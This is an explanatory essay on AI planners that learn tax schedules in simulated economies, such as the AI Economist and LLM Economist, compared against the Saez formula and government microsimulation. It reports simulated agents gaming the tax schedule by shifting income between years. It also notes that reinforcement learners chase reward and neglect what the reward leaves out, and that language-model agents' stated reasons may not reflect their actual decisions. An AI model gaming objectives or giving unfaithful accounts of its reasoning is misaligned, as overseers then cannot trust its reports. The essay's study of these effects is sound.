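# Should tax policies learned in simulated economies inform real fiscal decisions?

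## How tax rates are chosen and what a learned tax policy is

An income tax takes a share of what people earn, and in most countries that share rises with income. Legislatures set the rates, usually after economists in a finance ministry or parliamentary office have estimated how much money each option would raise and who would pay it. Some computer scientists instead build a simulated economy, fill it with simulated taxpayers, and train a program to find the tax rates that score best on some measure of welfare. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known example, and its rates outperformed a standard formula from economics inside the simulation. Whether rates found this way should influence real tax law depends partly on what governments already do.

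### Brackets and marginal rates

A tax schedule lists income brackets and the rate charged in each. The Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026) gives the seven rates in current US federal law as 10%, 12%, 22%, 24%, 32%, 35% and 37%. Each rate applies only to the income inside its bracket.

Zheng and colleagues copied the tax thresholds in their simulation from US law. The rate is 10% on the first $9,700, 12% from there to $39,475, and 22% from there to $84,200. Someone with $50,000 of taxable income pays $970 on the first slice, $3,573 on the second and about $2,316 on the remaining $10,525. The total is roughly $6,859, which makes their average tax rate 13.7%. Their marginal tax rate, the share of the next dollar of income that goes in tax, is 22%. A raise that carries someone over a threshold does not reduce their take-home pay,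 because the higher rate applies only to the dollars above the threshold.

The average rate determines how much a household has left to live on. The marginal rate determines how much a person keeps from an extra shift or a bigger contract, so economists focus on it when they discuss incentives.

These rates are set through politics. The 2017 tax law cut the top US rate from 39.6% to 37%, and neither figure came from a formula. The cut was due to expire after 2025, but Congress has since made it permanent.

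### The trade-off, and a formula for it

The standard argument for taxing high earners more is that the revenue can pay for transfers to people who have less, and an extra dollar usually helps a poor household more than a rich one. But a higher marginal rate also reduces the reward for earning, so some people work less, and others delay their pay, hide it, or take it in a form that is taxed lightly. All of these responses reduce the amount of income there is to tax.

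Economists summarise all of these reactions in one number, the elasticity of taxable income, which is the percentage change in reported income when the share kept after tax changes by one percent. Suppose the top rate goes from 37% back to 39.6%. A top earner then keeps 60.4 cents of an extra dollar instead of 63 cents, a drop of about 4%. Reported income falls by about 1% if the elasticity is 0.25, and by about 2% if it is 0.5.

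Saez (2000), in *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, showed how to get from that number to a tax rate. His result, in its simplest form, is the standard benchmark for learned tax policies:

T'(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e)

- T'(z) is the best marginal tax rate at income z.
- G is the welfare weight on people who earn more than z. It is the value the government places on one more dollar in their hands, measured in dollars of public funds. If G is 0.3, the government would give up 30 cents of revenue to leave them a dollar. If G is 0, it cares about these people only as a source of revenue.
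- a describes how thin the upper end of the income distribution is. A high value means that few people earn far more than z.
- e is the elasticity of taxable income.

The formula is easiest to follow at the top of the schedule. Suppose the top bracket starts at $400,000 and the people in it earn $1.2 million on average. The value of a is their average income divided by the part of it above the threshold, here 1.2 / 0.8, or 1.5. If the top rate rises by one percentage point and nobody reacts, each top earner pays $8,000 more on average, which is one percent of $800,000. Saez calls this the mechanical effect. But people do react, and the government loses the tax it used to collect on every dollar they stop reporting.

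The size of that loss depends on the starting rate. At a starting rate of 40% and an elasticity of 0.25, the average top earner reports about $5,000 less, and the government loses 40% of that, or $2,000, leaving a net gain of $6,000. At a starting rate of about 73%, the average top earner reports $11,000 less, and the government loses $8,000 in tax, leaving no net gain. Any higher rate would bring in less money and also leave top earners worse off, so a government that puts no weight on their extra consumption should stop there.

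The formula reaches the same place directly. With G = 0 and a = 1.5, an elasticity of 0.25 gives 1 / (1 + 0.375), or about 73%. An elasticity of 0.5 gives 1 / (1 + 0.75), or about 57%. That is a gap of sixteen points in the top tax rate, and it comes entirely from one estimate that economists find hard to pin down. (Both figures cover every tax on the extra dollar, including payroll, state and sales taxes, so neither compares directly with the 37% federal rate.)

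The rate also depends on a and G. Saez estimated a at close to 2 from US wage income for 1992 and 1993, which would lower the two answers to 67% and 50%. G is a value judgement that no data can supply. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 while keeping the elasticity at 0.25 gives 57% again, the same result as doubling the elasticity, so two economists could recommend the same rate while disagreeing about both human behaviour and fairness. Economists who agree on all the facts could also recommend rates sixteen points apart because they chose different values of G.

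The same reasoning determines the rates below the top. A higher marginal rate at one income level discourages people at that level from earning more, while everybody above it pays more tax with no change in their own marginal rate. The best rate at each level therefore depends on how many people earn that much and how many earn more. Zheng and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on the shape of this distribution. A long, fat upper tail leads to marginal rates that rise with income, while a thinner tail can lead to rates that fall.

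The elasticity depends partly on the opportunities for avoidance that the law leaves open, so a government can lower it by closing them. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) also objects to treating the elasticity as fixed, because it shifts once the rates change, and so the "optimal" rate moves as the government approaches it. This is a fair objection to using one estimate and never updating it. It is also one of the main reasons researchers give for letting a program search for rates by repeated trial, with taxpayers who can adjust each time.

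### How governments test a proposal now

Finance ministries and legislatures usually start with a draft proposal rather than using a formula to find the best tax. Analysts then estimate the proposal's effects with a microsimulation model, which applies tax rules to a large sample of real or representative tax records. Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* compares microsimulation to running a representative sample of households through tax-preparation software.

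The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group run jointly by the Urban Institute and the Brookings Institution, has documented its model in unusual detail. Its *Brief Description of the Tax Model* describes the work roughly as follows.

1. Analysts start from a file of anonymised federal tax returns. The Center's newest database draws on 207,696 records from the 2015 tax year, although the model still runs on an older one built from 2006 returns.
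2. They fill the gaps. Tax returns carry no direct information on wealth and little on family circumstances, and people who do not file are missing altogether, so the analysts match the file to census and household surveys.
3. They age the data. They increase the dollar amounts in line with official forecasts, then change how many households each record represents until the totals match published or projected figures.
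4. They run a tax calculator over every record twice, under current law and under the proposal. The difference is the first estimate of the change in revenue, and the individual results show who gains and who loses.
5. They adjust the revenue figure for behaviour.

That last step uses the elasticity again. The Center takes its values from published research and congressional methods. It generally assumes an elasticity that rises with income and reaches 0.25 for the top tenth of one percent, the same figure as in the worked example above. The Center uses lower elasticities for reforms that remove many deductions, and under the 2017 tax law it uses 0.20 at the top. It also assumes that people sell fewer assets when the capital gains tax goes up, and that this response is stronger in the first two years. It does not include changes in work that would alter the size of the economy, and its tables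 of winners and losers leave out most behavioural responses.

Official bodies work in a similar way. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Overview of CBO's Microsimulation Tax Model* (2018) describes a model that applies tax rules to a representative sample of filers for each year of the budget window. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, who produce the official revenue estimates for Congress, account for taxpayers' reactions but hold total national output fixed. For large reforms, they use separate models of the wider economy.

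Different models agree closely about simple changes to rates. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, ran the same reforms through two open-source models, one from Yale's Budget Lab and one from the Policy Simulation Library. Raising the top rate to 39.6% brought in $459 billion over ten years in the first model and $465 billion in the second. This suggests that the arithmetic is sound, but it is weaker evidence that the models predict behaviour correctly, since both could share a mistaken assumption. The models disagreed about a small cut in the top tax rate on capital gains, which cost $220 billion in one and $122 billion in the other. The Congressional Research Service traced most of that gap to the way each team had estimated capital gains from old tax records.

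In all of these models, a person supplies the tax schedule and the model estimates its effects. The models include only a few behavioural responses, taken from earlier empirical studies. This is one gap that simulators in which taxpayers learn might fill.

### What a planner does

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Brookings explains it with the video game Pong. The program begins by moving its paddle at random and receives a reward each time it returns the ball. After each attempt, the training process makes rewarded moves a little more likely in similar situations. Over many games, the program learns to play competently, although no programmer specified where the paddle should go. The method has an inherent weakness, because the program becomes good at collecting the reward and training does not steer it toward anything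 the reward leaves out.

In tax research, a program that learns to set tax rates in a simulated economy is called a planner. Its reward is based on a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's outcomes into one number to be maximised. The planner picks a tax schedule, the simulated taxpayers earn income and pay tax, and the training process uses the change in the welfare number to evaluate the schedule. The planner doesn't need to be given an elasticity, because taxpayers' reactions are part of the simulation and so affect its reward. According to Brookings, researchers were considering reinforcement learning for policy in simulated economies as early as 2004.

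Planners differ in how they search for tax rates. Zheng and colleagues' planner is a neural network trained over many simulated tax years. Karten and colleagues instead prompt a language model with a record of earlier tax schedules and their welfare scores, and the model proposes changes to the rates.

A tax policy learned in a simulated economy can take two forms. One is a fixed schedule, which a legislature could write into a statute like any other. The other is a rule for changing the schedule as the economy changes. Zheng and colleagues' planner learns such a rule and sets new rates at the start of every tax period. A rule is much harder to put before a legislature, because members would be voting on rates that nobody has seen yet.

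### Advice and delegation

In advisory use, people consult the tool's output and decide the tax themselves. A finance ministry might ask a planner for twenty schedules, discard the odd ones, run the rest through its microsimulation model and send one to the legislature, which debates and amends it. In delegated use, the tool's output sets the tax automatically, or officials adopt it with no real review. A law that sets next year's rates to whatever the planner computes would be a clear example. A committee that approves every recommendation without reading it is also delegating, even if its members describe the tool as advisory.

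Tax law already contains some automatic rules, such as the yearly adjustment of US income tax brackets for inflation, which needs no new vote. But Congress chose that rule, and anyone with the published price figures can check the result by hand. A neural network that resets seven tax rates is harder for legislators and taxpayers to follow.

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have adopted a learned tax policy, though a ministry could be experimenting in private. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) wrote in a later, journal version of the AI Economist work that AI was not yet widely adopted in economic policy design, and this is still true of setting tax rates.

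Governments are using AI in this area mostly for forecasting and administration. Vedomosti's *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, covers a finance ministry plan to forecast federal revenue with AI models. China Daily's *China taps AI for tax system modernization drive* (2026) describes 16 measures to speed up the processing of taxes and fees. Speck (2026), in *IFS Working Paper*, notes that the economists Justine Knebelmann, Victor Pouliquen and Bassirou Sarr ran an experiment in Senegal's capital that replaced officials' discretion with an algorithm in assessing property tax. This is closer to delegation, since the algorithm affects what a particular owner owes, but it assesses individual tax bills and does not design the tax schedule.

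Using AI for policy advice is closer to using a learned tax policy. Seo (2026), citing the Japanese business daily Nikkei, reported that Japan would bring autonomous AI into central government by the end of 2026 for more than 500 tasks, including policy planning and drafting budget requests. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, used an automated evaluation with multiple AI agents to assess 24 labour, welfare and tax measures for an economy in which AI displaces human work. Its non-binding recommendation is to build on a negative income tax, under which people below an income threshold receive money instead of paying tax.

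## How a tax schedule is learned inside a simulated economy

The AI Economist's simulated economy is small enough to describe almost completely, so it is a good example of how a planner arrives at a tax schedule. The 2022 journal version extended the 2020 original with a larger population, more maps and a tougher comparison with the Saez formula.

### A village of four or ten taxpayers

Zheng and colleagues call their tax simulator Gather-Trade-Build. It places four simulated taxpayers on a 25-by-25 grid, or ten on a 40-by-40 grid. The taxpayers move around collecting wood and stone, which reappear at random on certain squares. A taxpayer with one unit of each can build a house and earn 10 to 30 coins, depending on building skill. The coins come from an outside economy that the researchers did not model, since nobody in the simulation buys the house. Skill is fixed during a run and, together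 with starting position, is the main source of inequality.

Taxpayers can also trade wood and stone. They post offers of up to 10 coins a unit, and the program matches buyers with sellers as a stock exchange would. At every step a taxpayer has 50 possible actions: four moves, 44 trade offers, building a house, and doing nothing.

A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets. The bracket thresholds are fixed at the US ones, with one coin standing for $1,000, so the top bracket starts at about 510 coins. For each bracket, the planner can choose any multiple of 5% from 0% to 100% or keep last year's rate, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. Its inputs include market prices, what each taxpayer owns and what each one earned last year, but not anyone's skill. Real governments can't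 observe skill either, so they have to tax people's actual earnings rather than their earning potential.

At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and shares the revenue equally. Suppose the four taxpayers earn 200, 60, 30 and 30 coins and the rate is a flat 30%. The tax raises 96 coins, and each taxpayer gets 24 back. The top earner ends the year with 164 coins, and the two poorest have 45 each. The simulation has no other public spending, so the tax serves only to redistribute income.

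Sharing tax revenue equally among so few people lowers the effective marginal rate. Each of four taxpayers gets back a quarter of their own payment, so a 40% marginal rate takes only 30% of the next coin they earn. With ten taxpayers, it takes 36%. In a country of millions, the refund would be too small to notice.

### What the taxpayers are trained to maximise

Each taxpayer's reward is the change in its utility, a number that rises with money and falls with work. Zheng and colleagues use this formula:

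u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

- C is the number of coins the taxpayer has, after tax and redistribution.
- L is all the labour it has done so far. Building a house adds 2.1 units, moving or gathering adds 0.21, and trading adds 0.05.
- η controls how quickly extra coins lose their value. The researchers set it at 0.23, so a coin is worth about 0.35 units of utility to a taxpayer with 100 coins and about 0.20 to one with 1,000.

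The formula determines who works and at what. In the 2020 version, the least skilled of the four taxpayers earned 11.3 coins for a house and the most skilled earned 22.2. If both have 500 coins, one more house adds about 2.7 units of utility for the first and 5.3 for the second. Gathering the materials and building the house takes at least 2.5 units of labour, not counting any walking, so the least skilled taxpayer barely gains even with no tax. At a marginal rate of 40%, after allowing for the refund, the added utility falls to 1.9 and 3.7, so the most skilled taxpayer should keep building but the least skilled should stop.

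The taxpayers learn to specialise in roles that the researchers did not program. Those with low building skill gather wood and stone and sell them, while those with high skill buy materials and build. In one run that Zheng and colleagues described in 2020, the second most skilled taxpayer built several houses early on and then switched to collecting and selling.

All the taxpayers share a single neural network. It takes in a taxpayer's surroundings, possessions, skill, market prices and current tax rates, and produces a probability for each of the 50 actions. Because skill is an input, the same network can lead one taxpayer to build houses and another to gather stone. The planner has a separate network, and its reward is the change in social welfare, measured either as average utility weighted towards people with low incomes or as equality multiplied by productivity.

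### Why training both sides at once is difficult

Reinforcement learning is easiest when the environment stays fixed. In two-level learning it keeps shifting, because every change in tax rates alters which behaviour benefits taxpayers most, and every change in their behaviour alters which rates are best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) identifies this as the source of the instability.

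The worst problems come early in training, when taxpayers act more or less at random. Nearly every action takes labour, but very few earn coins. The untrained planner also picks tax rates at random, including some that take almost everything. A taxpayer can therefore learn to do nothing, since idling takes no labour. The planner then trains on an economy in which nobody works at any tax rate, so it cannot learn much about taxes.

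Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by introducing the difficulties gradually:

1. The taxpayers train for 50 million steps with no taxes at all. Labour is cheap at first and becomes more expensive, so they have a chance to discover that building and trading pay.
2. Taxes then begin, with a cap on marginal rates that starts at 10% and rises to 100%.
3. Early in this second phase, the planner has to choose its rates largely at random. The taxpayers experience many different schedules and learn to respond to whichever one is in force.
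4. The forced randomness fades, and the planner starts to look for better rates in earnest after about 30 million steps. Both sides then keep adapting to each other until the second phase reaches a billion steps.

The researchers encourage this randomness by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the planner's choices are. Entropy is highest when every rate is equally likely and zero when the planner always picks the same one. A large bonus keeps the planner trying different rates, and shrinking the bonus lets it settle on one.

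The staging helps but does not guarantee that training succeeds. Welfare still swung widely during early training, and the planner failed to improve when the randomness faded too quickly. Rawat notes that this method, like most in the field, has no proof of convergence, so researchers have to monitor the training to see whether it settles. Repeated runs in the same setting did end with similar schedules, which is some reassurance.

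Similar schedules could still all fall short of the best one, and a later experiment suggests that they do. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same four-taxpayer economy with a planner that first infers hidden traits, such as skill, from each taxpayer's behavior. This planner achieved clearly more equality than one trained with the standard algorithm Zheng and colleagues had used, at about the same productivity. They compared it only with other learning methods, so the experiment provides no new comparison with the Saez formula.

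### A test with a known answer

Zheng and colleagues first tried their method on a problem that economists can already solve. In this one-step economy, the planner sets the tax rates once, and then 100 people with hourly wages between 1.24 and 159.1 each decide once how many hours to work. Nobody trades, and one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else's earnings. Each person's utility is income after tax and redistribution, minus 0.0005 × hours^3.5.

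A person in this economy does best by working until the after-tax pay for one more hour just makes up for the extra effort. With these numbers, the best number of hours is proportional to the after-tax wage raised to the power 0.4. Someone with a wage of 20 works about 42 hours untaxed and about 32 hours at a marginal rate of 50%. The exponent is also the elasticity of taxable income, which is therefore 0.4 for everybody. These are almost exactly the conditions that the Saez formula assumes.

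The planner learned nearly the same schedule that the formula gives. Over five repetitions, the difference in welfare between the two was not statistically significant, while a simplified US schedule and no tax both produced much lower welfare. This is good evidence that the training method can find the right rates when they are known, but it doesn't show any advantage over the formula, which gives nearly the same rates with far less computation.

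### Results in the larger economy

Gather-Trade-Build has no known best schedule, so Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three alternatives: no tax, rates adapted from the 2018 US federal schedule, and the Saez formula. The taxpayers trained under each system, which gave them time to adapt. On the main map, the planner outperformed the Saez formula.

| Measure of welfare | 4 taxpayers | 10 taxpayers |
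|---|---|---|
| Utility, weighted towards low incomes | over 8% | 2% |
| Equality times productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |

These are averages over ten repetitions with different random starting points, and all four differences are statistically significant. The team also tried four maps on which water cut some of the ten taxpayers off from the wood. The planner scored highest on both measures on every map, although on one map its lead over the US schedule in equality times productivity could have been chance.

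Salesforce, the software company where most of the team worked, presented the move from four taxpayers to ten as a sign that the approach could work in larger economies. But the planner's lead shrank on both measures, and a fall from 8% to 2% is not encouraging, even though two population sizes are too few to establish a trend and the map grew as well.

The US schedule often beat the Saez formula on equality times productivity, especially with ten taxpayers. In those cases, the planner's improvement over the best available alternative was smaller than its lead over Saez.

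Rawat describes a 2024 study by Mi and colleagues that used a much larger population, 10,000 households, in an economy calibrated to US data. Seven learning methods all produced higher welfare than both a conventional optimisation method and a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate policies by repeated mutation and selection. This shows that researchers can run such training at a larger scale, but not whether the lead over Saez would hold there, because the study used different baselines.

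The AI Economist is also known for a 16% gain, which Salesforce still quotes and correctly attributes to the first release. In that version, Zheng and colleagues simulated four taxpayers, ran ten repetitions, and scored each tax system by multiplying equality by productivity. The planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula, the next best system. Compared with no tax, it raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%.

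The later 12% was measured against a stronger version of the Saez formula than that 16% was, so the lower figure does not show that the planner had become worse. In 2020 the researchers gave the formula an elasticity that they estimated from recent incomes and tax rates in the simulation. In 2022 they searched for the elasticity that made the formula perform best. They also changed other things, including the length of training, and the published figures do not show how much each change mattered.

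### The schedule the planner learned

In the four-taxpayer economy, Zheng and colleagues found that the learned tax schedule had its highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, equivalent to roughly $39,000 to $160,000. Its lowest rates were in the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 coins and from 160 to 510. Most tax schedules instead rise with income or, less often, fall.

Part of this shape makes sense under the Saez formula. Adding ten percentage points to the rate between 39 and 160 coins takes about 12 coins from somebody who earns 300 but doesn't change that person's marginal rate. The skilled builder therefore pays a large sum on income in that range and still keeps most of the coins from the next house. This is only a partial reading, because the schedule changed from map to map and the researchers could offer no intuitive explanation of its details.

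Under the learned tax schedule, transfers from the most skilled taxpayer to the others were 46% larger than under the alternatives, and equality was at least 9% higher. Less skilled taxpayers earned 9% more from trading. Incomes between 204 and 510 coins became at least 64% more common, while incomes in the top bracket became 92% rarer. The best builders seem to have learned to keep their incomes in the lightly taxed range below the top bracket.

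The 2020 planner had learned a somewhat different schedule for almost the same economy. Zheng and colleagues reported that its rate on incomes above 510 coins was higher than the top rate under either the US schedule or the Saez formula, with lower rates between 160 and 510.

### The elasticity puzzle

The Saez formula needs an elasticity, and a simulator is an unusually good place to measure one. Zheng and colleagues trained taxpayers under a series of flat taxes, recorded total income at each rate, and fitted a straight line:

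log(total income) = e × log(1 − tax rate) + constant

The slope, e, is the elasticity. Economists use similar regressions on real tax data, where many other things change along with the tax rate. Here the researchers controlled the tax rate themselves, and the estimate was about 0.87.

They then put a range of elasticities into the Saez formula, trained the taxpayers under each resulting schedule, and compared welfare. If the formula suited this economy, it should have done best with an elasticity near 0.87, but it did best with about 3 on both measures of welfare.

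With a = 1.5 and G = 0, the values used earlier for the top bracket, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 1 / (1 + 1.305), or about 43%. An elasticity of 3 gives 1 / (1 + 4.5), or about 18%. An economist who correctly measured the elasticity and applied the formula would have recommended more than twice the rate that worked best.

Zheng and colleagues mainly blame interactions between taxpayers. When the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins goes up, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone. Prices and sales fall, and the two least skilled taxpayers lose income, although they earn far too little to pay that rate. The Saez formula assumes that each person's response doesn't affect anyone else's income. A higher elasticity lowers the formula's tax rates, which crudely makes up for the damage it leaves out. The elasticity of 3 is best understood as a correction of this kind, not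 as evidence that these taxpayers earn 3% less when the share they keep falls by 1%.

The explanation is plausible, but the two estimates alone can't confirm it. The regression uses the taxpayers' combined income, so it already picks up some of the knock-on effects. The economy also departs from the formula's assumptions in other ways. It runs for ten tax years instead of one, and it has only four taxpayers, who can move income between years. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

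The puzzle also bears on how fair the comparison with the Saez formula was. In one way the comparison favored the formula, because the researchers tried a range of elasticities and kept the one that worked best. A finance ministry can't do that with its own economy. It has to use an estimate, which in this economy led to lower welfare, so a comparison closer to real practice would have given the planner a bigger lead.

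In other ways the comparison favoured the planner. The researchers tuned a single number in the formula, whereas the planner could adjust seven rates every year in response to prices and possessions as well as incomes. The planner was also trained directly on equality times productivity, the measure used to compare the two. Saez derived his formula for a single period without trade, and not to maximise that measure. The researchers also capped building skill, which cut off the upper end of the income distribution, and the formula then produced an unusual schedule in which rates fell as income rose.

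A simple search over fixed schedules, scored on the same measure of welfare, would have been a more informative comparison. If the best fixed schedule had scored close to the planner, most of the gain would have come from testing schedules inside the simulator, and researchers could have offered a legislature seven fixed rates instead of a neural network that resets them every year. Zheng and colleagues did test a simple linear planner in 2020, which performed much worse than the other serious options, but it also changed the rates over time.

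Rawat calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking depends on the chosen measure of welfare and the taxpayers can respond only in ways the simulator allows. This seems right. Salesforce went much further and announced that "AI does it better" in designing optimal tax policy, although the 2022 paper warns that its results are not ready for use as real policy. The experiments show that a flexible planner beat a one-period formula in several small economies where the formula's assumptions don't hold.

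The elasticity finding is a useful warning for real tax design because a well-measured elasticity can still lead to the wrong rate if taxing one group changes what other people earn. The size of the error probably doesn't carry over to a real economy, because one skilled builder in a village of four can move the whole market for wood and stone, while very few real taxpayers have that much influence.

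### Tax gaming

The simulated taxpayers also found a way to reduce their total tax bill by legally shifting income between years, a practice called tax gaming. It works whenever rates fall as income rises.

Under a tax of 40% on the first 50 coins earned in a year and 10% on anything above that, a taxpayer who earns 50 coins in each of two years pays 20 coins a year, or 40 in total. A taxpayer who earns nothing in the first year and 100 coins in the second pays 20 on the first 50 and 5 on the rest, or 25 in total. Both earned 100 coins, but the second paid 15 less because only 50 of their coins were taxed at 40%.

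If the rates are reversed, with 10% on the first 50 coins and 40% above, the steady earner pays 10 coins over two years and the uneven earner pays 25, so bunching income raises the total tax. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues observed that high earners shifted income between years under the learned schedule and the Saez formula, where rates fell over part of the income range, but not under the US schedule, where rates only rise.

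Taxpayers in this economy can easily game the tax schedule because only coins count as income. A builder can delay income by stockpiling wood and stone in one year and turning them into houses in the next. In a run from 2020, the most skilled taxpayer's income rose and fell from one tax year to the next, and Zheng and colleagues calculated that this taxpayer owed less than if the same total income had been spread evenly.

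The planner trained against this gaming, so its lead over the other systems already allows for it. It lost more revenue as gaming increased, but Zheng and colleagues report that it still collected the most overall. However, the learned schedule favours people who can choose when they get paid. A business owner who can delay an invoice might benefit from the drop in rates above 160 coins, while a nurse on a monthly salary could not, even if both earned the same over two years. Neither measure of welfare directly penalises that unfairness.

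Tax gaming is one of the better arguments for simulators with taxpayers who learn. The one-period Saez formula cannot represent it, and the researchers did not have to anticipate or program it. But training can reveal only the tricks the simulator allows. These taxpayers cannot hide income, set up a company or move abroad, so a schedule that would encourage all three in a real economy could still score well.

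## Planners and taxpayers built from language models

Zheng and colleagues' networks began with no knowledge of economics and needed about a billion steps of training. Since 2024, several groups have replaced the planner, the taxpayers or both with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it is given. The researchers describe the economy in a prompt, add a record of earlier decisions and their results, and ask for the next decision. The model itself doesn't change between tax years and improves only because the record in the prompt grows, which researchers call in-context learning.

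Researchers hope that a language model acting as the planner will need far fewer trials, because it has already processed a great deal of writing about taxes. They also hope that a model acting as a taxpayer will behave more like a real one, because it has processed a great deal of writing by ordinary people. The evidence for the first hope is much better than the evidence for the second.

### Fewer trials

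*Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a language model as the planner but kept players trained by reinforcement learning. The language models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both long out of date. They were tested in three small games, but only one, Harvest, involved a tax. In Harvest, seven players pick apples that grow back only if enough are left nearby, and the planner taxes recent pickings at three rates. The paper compared the language models with the AI Economist's training method, a related method called MetaGrad, and three bandit algorithms, which try options from a fixed menu and gradually favour the ones that give the best results.

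In Harvest, GPT-4o mini settled on a policy after about 36,000 steps, compared with 984,000 for the AI Economist's method, and its final payoff was slightly higher. These counts exclude the steps in which players adapted to each policy. In a second game, Clean Up, players have to leave the apples to clean a river. The language models were again more than 20 times faster, but their final payoffs were 36 and 39, compared with the AI Economist's 44. The best policy paid players heavily for cleaning, but the language models tended to avoid extreme settings. They also got stuck making small changes to their earlier answers. These tendencies could be a handicap in tax design if the best schedule is unusual.

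Gasztowtt and colleagues also replaced everything the AI Economist's planner observes in Gather-Trade-Build with constants, and the planner performed just as well. So its ability to react to prices and possessions seems to have added nothing, and a fixed schedule might have done equally well. They ran only three repetitions, so they could have missed a small difference.

### The LLM Economist

Karten and colleagues use a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, for both the planner and the 100 workers in their main experiments. Each worker has a fixed skill level, chooses to work from 0 to 100 hours a week, and earns an income equal to skill multiplied by hours. The program divides the tax revenue equally among the workers. Workers cannot trade, save or change jobs.

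The researchers draw each worker's skill from a curve fitted to incomes in the 2023 American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. They also give each worker a written persona. One is a 32-year-old start-up founder who works more than 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Another is a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. A third is a retired school principal, although workers in this economy earn money only from the hours they choose to work.

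The workers come in two versions. The first has a standard utility formula, much like the AI Economist's. The second, which Karten and colleagues call bounded, uses the same formula but subtracts a penalty whenever the language model playing the persona judges that the persona is dissatisfied with its taxes. In one example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 is judged satisfied because they keep 68 cents of the next dollar, above their target of 65 cents.

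Each tax year, the planner receives summaries of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best tax schedule so far. It can then raise or lower each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points. To calculate welfare, each worker's utility is divided by their pre-tax income and the results are added up, so the utility of a worker earning $20,000 counts five times as much as that of a worker earning $100,000.

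The length of the tax year made a large difference:

| Steps in a tax year | Total steps | Tax years (approx.) | Welfare, as a share of the computed optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

Workers take about 120 steps to finish adjusting to new rates, so in an eight-step year the planner evaluates a schedule while workers are still reacting to it. Extra chances to revise the rates cannot explain the improvement, because the run with the longest years had the fewest chances.

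The wording of the prompt mattered almost as much. The planner reached 84.9% of the optimum when told both to explore new schedules and to settle on good ones, 77.9% without the instruction to explore, and 63.0% without the instruction to settle. Results also varied by model, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both reaching about 98% and Llama reaching 90%.

These scores measure how well the system optimises and are no evidence that the workers resemble people. The workers' prompts contain hints. If cutting hours lowered a worker's utility, the prompt includes that result and the conclusion that hours should rise. In the version without the satisfaction penalty, the response to a tax therefore comes mostly from the formula the researchers wrote, and the language model is a compute-intensive way of maximising it.

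### Did it beat the Saez formula?

Karten and colleagues report results in which the planner did worse than Saez in both settings they tested. Yet they claim in their abstract that it improves welfare relative to Saez, and in their list of contributions they claim only similar welfare.

With bounded workers and the seven US brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over current US rates, and the schedule labelled Saez raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule again did better with three brackets and the standard utility formula. The researchers report that the planner came within 10% to 35% of the Saez optimum overall, so calling the two "similar" overstates the planner's performance.

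Both Saez schedules had an advantage, however, because they began from the planner's own solution. In the seven-bracket case, the team could not estimate a single elasticity, so they tried variations on the planner's rates along a grid and kept the best. This is a local search, and the Saez label fits it poorly. In the three-bracket case, they did use the formula, estimating elasticities from small changes around the planner's schedule. The comparison shows that a little extra searching improves on the language model's answer, but a finance ministry choosing between the two methods would also want to know how the formula performs by itself, which was not tested.

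The 93% gain over US rates also calls for caution, because much of it may simply reflect more favorable responses to the new rates from a small language model playing taxpayers. The researchers set the dissatisfaction penalty so that a tax one bracket out of line with a persona's wishes halves that worker's utility. Removing that mismatch therefore doubles the worker's utility, even if hours and income stay the same. For one worker whose utility they plot over time, the planner's revisions removed nearly the whole penalty.

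In an optional version, the workers vote each year between the current planner and a challenger after reading both platforms. With three workers, two kept voting each other in as planner and left the third with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped under good tax schedules and drifted under poor ones. These results fit badly with the paper's claim that voting stabilises long-run outcomes. Karten and colleagues also consider it an advantage that their agents write out their reasons, though the written reasons need not be what produced the decisions.

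### TaxAgent and its successors

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also uses language models for both the planner and the taxpayers, in an economy with prices, wages, savings and unemployment. Each of 50 households decides how much to work and spend, and reviews its past decisions every quarter. The planner adjusts seven tax rates over 120 simulated months. The team compared this planner with the Saez formula, US federal rates and no tax, and scored each system by multiplying equality by average wealth, their measure of productivity.

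For the first 40 months the planner had no clear advantage over the Saez formula or the US rates, but after that it consistently outperformed both. Inflation was about 8% under the planner and lowest under Saez. The untaxed economy did worst on every measure, with low productivity and unemployment above 10%. In the AI Economist's village, by contrast, the learned taxes lowered output. Whether taxes raise or lower output in these simulators seems to depend on how researchers build the economy, which is a good reason not to take either ranking as advice.

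More recent designs use language models for only part of the work. In *Think, Speak, Decide* (2025), households learn by reinforcement learning, and a language model interprets written economic news for each of them.

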